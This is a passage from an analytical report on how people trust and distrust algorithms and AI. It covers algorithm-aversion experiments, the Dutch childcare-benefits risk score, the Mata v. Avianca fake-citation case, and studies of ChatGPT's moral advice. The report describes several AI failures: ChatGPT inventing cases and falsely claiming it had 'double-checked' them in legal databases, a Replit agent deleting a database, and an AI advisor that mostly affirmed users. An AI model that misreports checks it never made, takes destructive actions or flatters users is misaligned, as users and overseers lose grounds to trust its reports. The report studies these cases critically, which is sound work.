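The model was equally opaque to every group, so the studies don't test directly whether opacity caused the aversion. The last row of the table gives some evidence against that explanation. Those participants chose between the model and a stranger whose forecasts they might see, but whose reasoning was also hidden. Watching the model made them less likely to choose it, while watching the stranger err did not have the same effect on their willingness to choose the stranger. If hidden reasoning were the whole cause, they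 should have become less willing to choose the stranger too.

Participants' beliefs may be another cause. They tended to think algorithms were better at weighing information consistently, but people were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone who believes this may see a person's error as a lapse but expect a formula's to recur. This might also explain why participants in the target-detection experiment forgave the aid when they were given a reason for its errors, though neither experiment tested this.

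### When people accept a model they know to be imperfect

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found a way to reduce the aversion without explaining anything. In their 2018 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people forecast the maths percentiles of 20 real high school students. The researchers told the participants that a model was available and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

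Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The people who could make changes also forecast more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by fewer than five on average.

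A later study in the same paper found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In another study, people who could adjust the forecasts kept their confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to keep using it. The benefit came from being able to make adjustments, since these participants knew no more about how the model worked than those who had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all.

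Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people dislike being unable to step in when they suspect the model is wrong. In this report's terms, the unchangeable model can be read as an oracle, and people preferred something closer to a tool. This is an inference, because the researchers asked about confidence and choice rather than these roles. However, people's adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, and in the long run participants did better with limited freedom to adjust than with unlimited freedom.

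The 32% is further evidence against blind trust, since those people had only read the model's average error and had not seen it make any mistakes. Professional forecasters can be just as reluctant. The paper cites Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 survey of 149 professionals, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight.

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and follow advice more closely when they think it came from an algorithm. They also point out that researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about how seeing an algorithm err affects whether people choose it.

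On this reading, both findings can be true. People may give an algorithm's advice extra weight at first and abandon it too readily when they see it fail. That would support a mild version of the claim, in which people start with a good opinion of the algorithm rather than blind trust in it. But the tasks also differ, because taking advice into account is less of a commitment than letting a model decide your pay. People may welcome a second opinion from a model they would not put in charge.

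### After a chatbot gets it wrong

Unlike a forecasting model, which outputs a number, a chatbot can apologise for a wrong answer or explain it. Agents now also write accounts of their own failures, as Replit's coding agent did after deleting a database. It is still uncertain whether such statements restore trust, but some recent work is relevant.

*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of AI shopping assistants that Abbas, Junaid and Smerat published in August 2026. They interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered wrong AI output while shopping online, then ran a survey experiment with 590 people in 15 European countries. Each participant read a short scenario in which an assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information. Some also saw a notice meant to make the system more transparent.

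After the wrong recommendation, people felt much more strongly that the assistant had failed to meet expectations, with an average score of 4.48 against 2.18 after the accurate one. Those who felt this more strongly reported more checking, rated the assistant as less competent and revised their trust further. The people who revised their trust most were less inclined to keep using the assistant or buy the product. Once the researchers accounted for this change in trust, the error had no significant direct effect on what people intended to do.

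Checking more after a wrong answer seems a more measured response than outright rejection, and it is what calibrated trust requires. But participants were reacting to a story about shopping, and they may act differently with a real assistant than they said they would. The experiment randomised the error and the notice but not the later steps in the chain, so the evidence for the path from disappointment to intention is correlational.

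The notice did not significantly soften people's reaction to a wrong answer. Those who rated the system as transparent did react differently, but they gave their ratings after reading the scenario, so their reaction may have influenced the ratings. In interviews, consumers said that apologies and broad explanations were less useful than changes that would prevent the next error, but the researchers did not compare these remedies experimentally.

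Better performance may not restore lost trust either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) studied whether distrust might help people who received classifications from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In *AI study shows*, a Paderborn University news item about the research, Peters reports that trust and distrust did not return to their original levels when the AI's performance improved again. He says it is a common finding that trust is easy to lose and hard to gain.

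Whether a lasting loss of trust is a mistake depends on what people knew. If an AI gets worse and then better without explanation, a sensible user might remain wary, because it could get worse again. The distrust in the soldier and forecasting experiments is easier to call excessive, because the researchers knew that following the aid or the model would have given better results.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits score

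The people who lost trust in these experiments were using the system themselves, whereas in the Netherlands civil servants used a risk score and parents suffered the consequences.

The Dutch government refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to the 2020 investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authorities pay it in advance and work out the entitlement afterwards, so a family may have to repay some of it.

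In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to estimate how likely an application was to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws heavily on the authority's investigation, describes how the model worked. The model's developers compared past applications known to be correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, and an application's risk score was the sum of the points for each factor that applied. Applications scored higher the more they resembled earlier ones that officials had classed as inaccurate. The model could also change how it worked as it learned from experience, without a programmer changing it.

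One factor in the risk score was Dutch citizenship, and non-citizens received higher scores. The government argued that this did not use nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International replied, reasonably, that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model doesn't distinguish between Ghanaians and Germans.

The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for review. It gave no reason for the high scores, so the civil servant knew that an application was suspect but not whether the cause was a missing document, an unusual income or the applicant's citizenship.

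A family's payments also stopped as soon as the model selected it. The civil servant then asked for more evidence, and could label the parents fraudsters however small the error. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything and end the benefit.

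Families had to repay sums that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Those on low incomes often owed the most, because they had received the most. Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt, and the strain broke up marriages. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

Outsiders uncovered the practice through its results and records that had little to do with the model. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authorities kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost the benefit. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated, and the data protection authority opened its inquiry.

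In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The scandal became widely known in 2018, and that October the tax authorities stopped using nationality in the risk score. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

The data protection authority had reported in July 2020. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, recalled endorsing its conclusions. The authority later fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, the trade publication Computable reported. Part of the offence was keeping data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities that should have been deleted by January 2014. Those records were separate from the risk score's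 yes-or-no citizenship factor.

### What the score did and what the law did

In its report, Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and the obstruction of complaints among the other causes.

The score mainly chose whom to investigate. It made people without Dutch citizenship more likely to come under suspicion, and it stopped payments before anyone had looked at the file. Law and policy mostly determined what happened after that. The same errors would have done much less damage if a false alarm had led to a phone call and a request for a signature.

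Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the tax authorities searched their databases for applicants with that nationality and investigated all 6,047 of them.

Another rule did great harm even though it was easy to understand. Without checking, the tax authorities recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against parents labelled as fraudsters who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. That barred them from paying in instalments.

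The civil servants had the power to act on flagged applications but worked without reasons for the scores. They may have acted because they believed the scores, but this is an inference. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave officials a motive to find against parents whatever they thought of the model. The rules also allowed them to reclaim money over a trivial error, such as a missing signature, so a civil servant who had no faith in the score could have made the same decision.

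Settling the matter would require knowing how often civil servants cleared applications that the model had flagged, and how they treated similar applications without a high score. Payments stopped whether or not any civil servant trusted the score, because the tax authorities had built that step into the process.

The collapse was also unlike the one in the experiments. It came from parents, journalists, regulators and members of parliament who objected to what the government had done, not from civil servants who had watched the model make mistakes. Most of these critics had never used the model, and if anything they reacted late. Four government advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble.

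### What the EU AI Act would require

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits are high-risk, with some exceptions. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

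Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of one of these systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it will presumably have little practical effect before then. Nordqvist notes that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since 2 August 2026. The shopping study gives little reason to expect such a notice to reduce the effect of a wrong answer.

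These rules would have addressed failings in the Dutch case. A civil servant who isn't given the reason for a score can't interpret it, and a parent who knows the main elements of a decision can produce the missing document or point out the mistake. The Act does not ban black-box systems for detecting social security fraud outright, but Amnesty International has called on the Dutch government to stop using them.

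The rules on automation bias are less certain to work. Someone can know that people tend to over-rely on computers and still over-rely on them. If explanations affect civil servants as they did the participants in the target-detection experiment, they could increase confidence in a poor score. An authority would have to check, using cases with known answers, whether its staff had become better at catching the score's errors. Explanations for the parents would be valuable even if they didn't improve the staff's judgment, because parents know things about their own case that the authority doesn't.

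### How much of the claim holds

The claim is weakest in describing people's trust as blind. People in the experiments often began with a favourable view of the aid or model, but their confidence was moderate, and many refused a model after just reading its average error. The Dutch authorities relied on their risk score to an alarming degree, but an institution's procedures can make it rely on a score even when its staff have little trust in it.

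There is good evidence that people lose trust in a system after seeing it make errors, sometimes too much. People turned away from aids and models that would have served them better than their own judgment. But confidence in the forecasting model usually fell by less than half a point on a five-point scale, and many people kept using it when they could make small corrections, so "rejected altogether" is an overstatement.

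Opacity explains less of this loss of trust than claimed. People lost trust in an aid even though they had read about how it worked, yet they forgave errors by human forecasters whose reasoning they couldn't see. Giving people a reason for the errors helped preserve trust, even in bad aids. In the Netherlands, opacity did worse damage than reducing trust. It left parents unable to answer an accusation that nobody would explain to them, and it made the discrimination harder for outsiders to find.

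## The lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real

ChatGPT will answer almost any question about its own output. In 2023 a New York lawyer asked it whether a court case it had cited was real. It replied, falsely on both counts, that it had double-checked and that the case existed.

By his own later account, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real only after he had filed them and a judge had threatened to punish him. The court record doesn't quite support the common version of the story, in which the chatbot reassured him into filing fake cases. The episode is better evidence of what he thought ChatGPT was than of how its assurance affected him.

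### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

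Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used for work. His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it replied with general statements and no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up."

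One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT presented as a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court. Schwartz quoted it at length in a brief that the firm filed on 1 March 2023. He was not admitted to practise in the court where the brief was filed, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered the firm to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated what looked like excerpts, and the firm filed those for six of the cases. The excerpts contained errors that a reader could spot. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but turns into a complaint by an Anish Varghese after an airline denied him boarding on an overbooked flight. Another invented opinion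 cites itself as precedent.

On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not penalise him. Schwartz then admitted in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT, and attached screenshots of a chat. Mind Matters (2023) printed part of it. Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the earlier confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also told him that the other cases were real.

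The affidavit strongly suggested that Schwartz had asked these questions before one of the filings and had believed the answers. Twelve days later he swore that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he "highly suspected" that the case was not real, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel held the conflicting accounts against him. If the later account is right, ChatGPT's assurance came too late to influence either filing, and it made him trust ChatGPT less.

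If Schwartz is to be believed, the look of the cases had persuaded him earlier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes his sworn declaration, which mentions the case captions, the judges' names and the detailed facts. He had also asked ChatGPT for the full cases, and when it gave him only a "brief excerpt" of each, he assumed that it was picking out the relevant passages. He was already asking ChatGPT to back up its own cases weeks before he asked it outright whether one was real.

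On 22 June 2023, Castel ordered Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

### "Like a super search engine"

Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". When Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, he thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," and supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get hold of. He had looked for *Varghese* himself before at least one of the filings and had not found it either.

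By his own account, Schwartz misread the failed search because he thought ChatGPT was a search engine. A search engine can only return something that exists, so if a second database doesn't have a case it returned, that database probably has a gap. But ChatGPT generates text, so the likelier explanation was that it had made the case up.

A search engine sounds like a tool, and in some ways Schwartz used ChatGPT as one. He set the goal and told it which conclusion he wanted. But he treated it as an oracle when he relied on it to determine what the law was and trusted it over other databases that contradicted it. So what users call a system may not match the role they give it.

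Schwartz was facing sanctions when he said this, and an honest misunderstanding was the most favorable explanation he could offer. Castel accepted that his remorse was sincere but called it "highly dubious" that until May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases.

### Why the assurance was worthless

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for a supporting case, the model generated the kind of text that usually follows such a request, with two parties' names, a volume and page number, a court and a year. It had learned the form of a citation from many real ones. As Schwartz used it, ChatGPT did not consult a legal database or compare its output with a list of existing cases.

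When the lawyer asked whether the case was real, the same kind of model again generated a likely reply. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) points out that "yes, I double-checked" is a common answer when one person asks another if they are sure. He guesses that the training text contained huge numbers of such exchanges. ChatGPT could not double-check anything, so its reply described a check that had never happened. It generated the mention of Westlaw and LexisNexis in the same way.

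A "yes" is evidence that a case exists only if the model would have been less likely to say yes to an invented one. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after "yes" = odds before × P(yes if real) / P(yes if invented)

Suppose half of a model's citations are real, and a user asks it whether one of them is. If the answer is yes for 95% of the real citations and 95% of the invented ones, a yes leaves the odds even, so the user has learned nothing. If the answer were yes for only 20% of the invented ones, a yes would raise the odds that the citation is real to nearly 5 to 1. The screenshots don't show ChatGPT's actual rates, but it confirmed as real every invented case Schwartz is known to have asked about.

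In principle, a model's answers about its own output can carry some information. When Willison asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarise *Varghese*, it sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes apologised that it could find nothing about it. Someone who asked several times in fresh conversations might have noticed the inconsistency. Looking the case up in Westlaw would still have been far quicker, and it works because Westlaw's contents don't depend on what ChatGPT wrote.

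### What models know and what readers think they know

Models can have a rough measure of their own reliability that their wording doesn't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's internal confidence with the confidence of people reading its explanations.

They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 for multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. On the exam questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. On the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Schwartz asked ChatGPT a similar question, but he saw only its reply, not the probability behind it.

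The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' default explanations.

In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on exam questions and 78% on trivia. Readers were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by being too confident.

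The researchers had chosen many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to better results could reasonably have expected more, and people may overestimate a chatbot less in ordinary use. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the model's own confidence separated them fairly well.

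In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the same answers, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically ran to 115 words and its short ones to 34. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) likewise found that one-sided explanations persuade more than they inform.

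Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "not sure" went with low confidence and "sure" with high. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than with the default explanations, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong. This only simulates the effect of matched wording, because no participant saw it throughout. People who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, or stop noticing them.

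Matched wording didn't help people choose better answers, however. On the exam questions, participants had no expertise to draw on, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time after reading it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. ChatGPT's "does indeed exist" was the "sure" wording without any basis. A lawyer who instead reads "I am not sure this case exists" can look it up, so honest wording could help more in law than it did in the experiment.

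### Search tools and the errors they leave

A chatbot that says it has checked a case may now have done so, because many can search the web or query a database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit. One compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Another lets an AI assistant look up cases in that database while it works.

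Such a lookup would have caught *Varghese*, but not a real case cited for something it doesn't support. To catch that error, Hicks recommends reading the cited case carefully. To find decisions that have since been overturned, Hicks recommends a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice an unnecessary concession in a brief.

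Search doesn't rule out wrong answers either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may well do better. But in November 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England was in trouble for citing an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). People who see an answer on a search page have more reason than Schwartz did to think it was looked up.

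### The record since 2023

Figures for such cases usually come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the Paris-based researcher Damien Charlotin. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. It doesn't include fake citations that nobody noticed.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving lawyers at more than 800.

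Charlotin's quarterly count is now falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first seven and a half weeks of the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. In February, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", which now looks too pessimistic, at least for wholly invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes the same court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Those are harder to spot, so some of the decline may be a shift towards errors that courts miss.

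Courts continue to penalise lawyers, and how a lawyer responds when caught seems to matter a good deal:

- The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for several invented citations and for evasive answers about them, as Coale (2026) reports in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*.
- A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
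- In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

The database totals don't show how many of these lawyers asked a chatbot to confirm its own citations, as Schwartz did, and lawyers' own accounts call for caution. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 sanctions cases and found common excuses among lawyers hoping for a lighter penalty. A lawyer's claim that the chatbot said its citations were real could be an honest report or another excuse, and in Schwartz's case the court had two sworn versions of events.

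### Was it just negligence?

Perhaps none of this has much to do with what lawyers think a chatbot is. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with two fictitious citations from a lawyer who denied using generative AI to write that part of her brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined where the citations came from, but referred her for possible discipline because lawyers have the same duty to verify what they file with or without AI.

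LoDuca's conduct supports this view. He signed a brief full of invented cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and not because of anything he believed about ChatGPT. He relied on Schwartz's work without checking it, as Schwartz had relied on the chatbot's.

Willison hoped that publicity about the case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Yet most of the decisions in the database came two or more years later, when few lawyers can still have thought that ChatGPT was a search engine that never made things up. *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (Melendez, 2026) describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that it would not happen again and then cited more nonexistent cases. Knowing that the system can invent cases evidently doesn't make everyone check. But many more lawyers were using chatbots by then, and nobody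 has counted the briefs that lawyers did check, so the profession as a whole may have become more careful.

Negligence fits Schwartz less well. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would merely have been unreasonable, but he found that Schwartz had strong signs that two of the cases did not exist and avoided confirming it. A merely careless lawyer would not have looked for *Varghese*, whereas Schwartz looked, failed to find it and still stood by it. Either he was hiding the problem or he trusted ChatGPT over the database, and only the second explanation depends on the role he gave ChatGPT. Castel leaned towards thinking he was hiding the problem, at least after Avianca's lawyers had questioned the cases.

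Negligence probably explains most of these cases among lawyers, since looking up the invented citations would have exposed them whatever the lawyer believed. It is a less convincing explanation for people representing themselves, who make up most of the database. They have no training in checking citations, and Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. The chatbot then takes the place of a lawyer, whose word on the law they would normally have accepted without checking.

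## Moral advice from ChatGPT, with and without reasons

In the experiment that most directly tested whether giving reasons for a chatbot's moral advice matters, the reasons made the advice seem more plausible, but people were no more likely to follow it. This is surprising because someone who asks a chatbot whether it is right to kill one person to save five can't look up the answer, as a lawyer can with a doubtful citation. They can only weigh the chatbot's reasons against their own judgment, so the reasons ought to matter a great deal.

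Taking such a verdict from a chatbot is a form of moral delegation, which means letting a system make a moral judgment or carry out a morally loaded act in one's place. Research on judgments mostly uses invented dilemmas, while research on acts uses small sums of real money.

### The footbridge dilemma

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander on a footbridge could stop it by pushing a large stranger onto the track, which would kill the stranger. Utilitarians, who want the best outcome for the greatest number, tend to favour pushing. Kantians object to using a person merely as a means. In a second version, the bystander can flip a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

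In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in December 2022, two weeks after its release, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

A week later, online participants each read one of the two dilemmas and one of six answers from ChatGPT. Some were told that the answer came from an AI chatbot, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The advice shifted people's judgments in both dilemmas. In the footbridge case it reversed the majority view, and naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference.

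Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and they may have been right. According to the researchers' later paper, 63% of the people ChatGPT had advised to push the stranger thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those it had advised against pushing. If opinion without advice would have been somewhere in between, the two shifts add up to 38 points, an average of 19 per group. ChatGPT could have produced that gap by changing the minds of about one person in five, while the other four would have made the same judgment anyway.

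The judgments that people said they would have made on their own are better evidence. These hypothetical judgments differed with the advice people had read by nearly as much as their actual judgments did. If participants could discount the advice, the hypothetical judgments should have been about the same whichever advice they had read. The advice had a significantly smaller effect on the hypothetical judgments only when it was about the footbridge dilemma and came from the moral advisor. Participants also had less confidence in other people, as only 67% thought that the others in the study would have judged the same way without advice.

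### The same advice with the argument removed

ChatGPT's answers contained both advice and an argument for it, so either could have influenced people. In May 2023 the researchers ran a second experiment to separate the two, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025). They used only the footbridge dilemma and two of the earlier answers, one for pushing and one against. Each answer had one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Half of the conditions left out the argument. As before, the advice came either from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor.

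The analysis covers 1,269 people. The first two rows of the table give the share who thought it right to push the stranger. The ratings, from 0 to 6, are averages among people who followed the advice.

| | ChatGPT, with reasons | ChatGPT, no reasons | Moral advisor, with reasons | Moral advisor, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to push | 70% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Advised not to push | 27% | 23% | 18% | 19% |
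| Difference | 43 points | 54 points | 57 points | 59 points |
| Plausibility of the advice | 4.31 | 3.49 | 3.79 | 3.13 |
| Moral authority of the advisor | 2.79 | 2.29 | 3.19 | 2.83 |

The results give no sign that reasons made the advice more influential. The differences are slightly smaller with reasons than without, though chance could easily explain that. Each ChatGPT percentage is based on an average of about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small increase in influence but probably not a large one.

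Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons. Among all participants, including those who rejected the advice, reasons raised the average plausibility rating from 3.29 to 3.95 for ChatGPT and from 3.12 to 3.76 for the moral advisor. From these ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the reasons worked.

### Advice as a way out

Krügel and colleagues think people take the advice because the dilemma is distressing. Both options are terrible, so people welcome anything that settles the matter. On this account, they accept the verdict first and look for a justification afterwards.

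People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than followers of the moral advisor rated that advisor's, yet they found identical advice more plausible. Based partly on these ratings, the researchers suggest that people who couldn't justify their choice by the advisor's standing justified it by the quality of the advice instead.

Other explanations also fit the numbers. People may have expected little from a chatbot in early 2023 and rated it generously when it produced a sensible sentence. The researchers also didn't measure distress or relief. They inferred the wish to escape because neither plausibility nor authority seemed to drive people's judgments.

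*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides some independent support. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. People with a strong fear of making the wrong decision were more easily influenced by either source, while trust in AI was unrelated to how far people followed its advice. This would be expected if people were using advice to relieve themselves of a choice. But Ikeda also found that advice did not influence some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, which an account that starts from distress does not easily explain.

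Accepting a verdict regardless of its reasons resembles treating the system as an oracle, but even the people who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority below the midpoint of the scale. Apparently, people can accept a verdict from a source they wouldn't call an authority. Nobody asked them what role they thought ChatGPT played.

The two experiments have other limits. Participants spent about five minutes on a famous hypothetical case, reading someone else's exchange with a chatbot. The chatbot's answers date from December 2022, and by the time of the second paper ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side. No group judged the case without advice, so the percentages measure only how far apart the two kinds of advice pushed people, not how far each moved them from their own view.

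The exclusions may also have exaggerated the effect. In both studies, the researchers analysed only participants who could correctly identify both the advisor and the advice afterwards. In the first, that was 767 of 1,851 (41%). The researchers had announced this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results. But people who skimmed the advice and ignored it were probably more likely to be excluded than people who acted on it.

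The footbridge dilemma is also an unusually poor test of how much reasons matter, because the main ones are already in the story. Anyone who hears that one death would prevent five knows the case for pushing, and most people feel the case against it. An argument might matter more if it told readers something they didn't know, such as which decisions a parent with early dementia can still legally make.

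### When the advisor goes along with the person

Krügel and colleagues randomly assigned the verdict each participant read, so many participants read advice they would otherwise have disagreed with. In an ordinary conversation, however, a chatbot can respond to what the person already wants. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advice given in conversation, using a decision about real money, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*.

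Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
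| Advisor's words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Conversations in which the advisor suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Advisors who affirmed what the person was doing | 87% | 47% | – |

Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more rational than the human advisors, and its advice as more convincing. The differences were large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The AI was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendation. Yet donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

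The most likely explanation is that the AI seldom pushed people toward a particular choice. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors'. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated each person's point of view. None of the AI advisors and only 3% of the human ones openly challenged what the participant was doing.

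The donation experiment is consistent with the footbridge experiments, because a fixed verdict can move people who would have judged otherwise, while an advisor that mostly agrees with them has little to change. It also shows that trust in an advisor can rise a lot without any visible effect on behaviour. Some of that trust may come from the agreement, because people who found their advisor more sycophantic (readier to side with them) also found it less manipulative. This was true of human advisors too.

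Donations after talking to the AI did not differ significantly from donations with no advice, but the results are compatible with people giving anywhere from about £10 less to about £1 more. A £10 drop would be a third of the average donation. Participants with an advisor had stated a provisional amount before the chat, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Only 64% of those talking to a human believed that they were, although restricting the analysis to those who did left the main results unchanged.

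### Knowing that an AI wrote it

Participants in the footbridge experiments followed advice about equally whether or not they knew that ChatGPT had written it. But other researchers have found that being told the source affects what people say they prefer.

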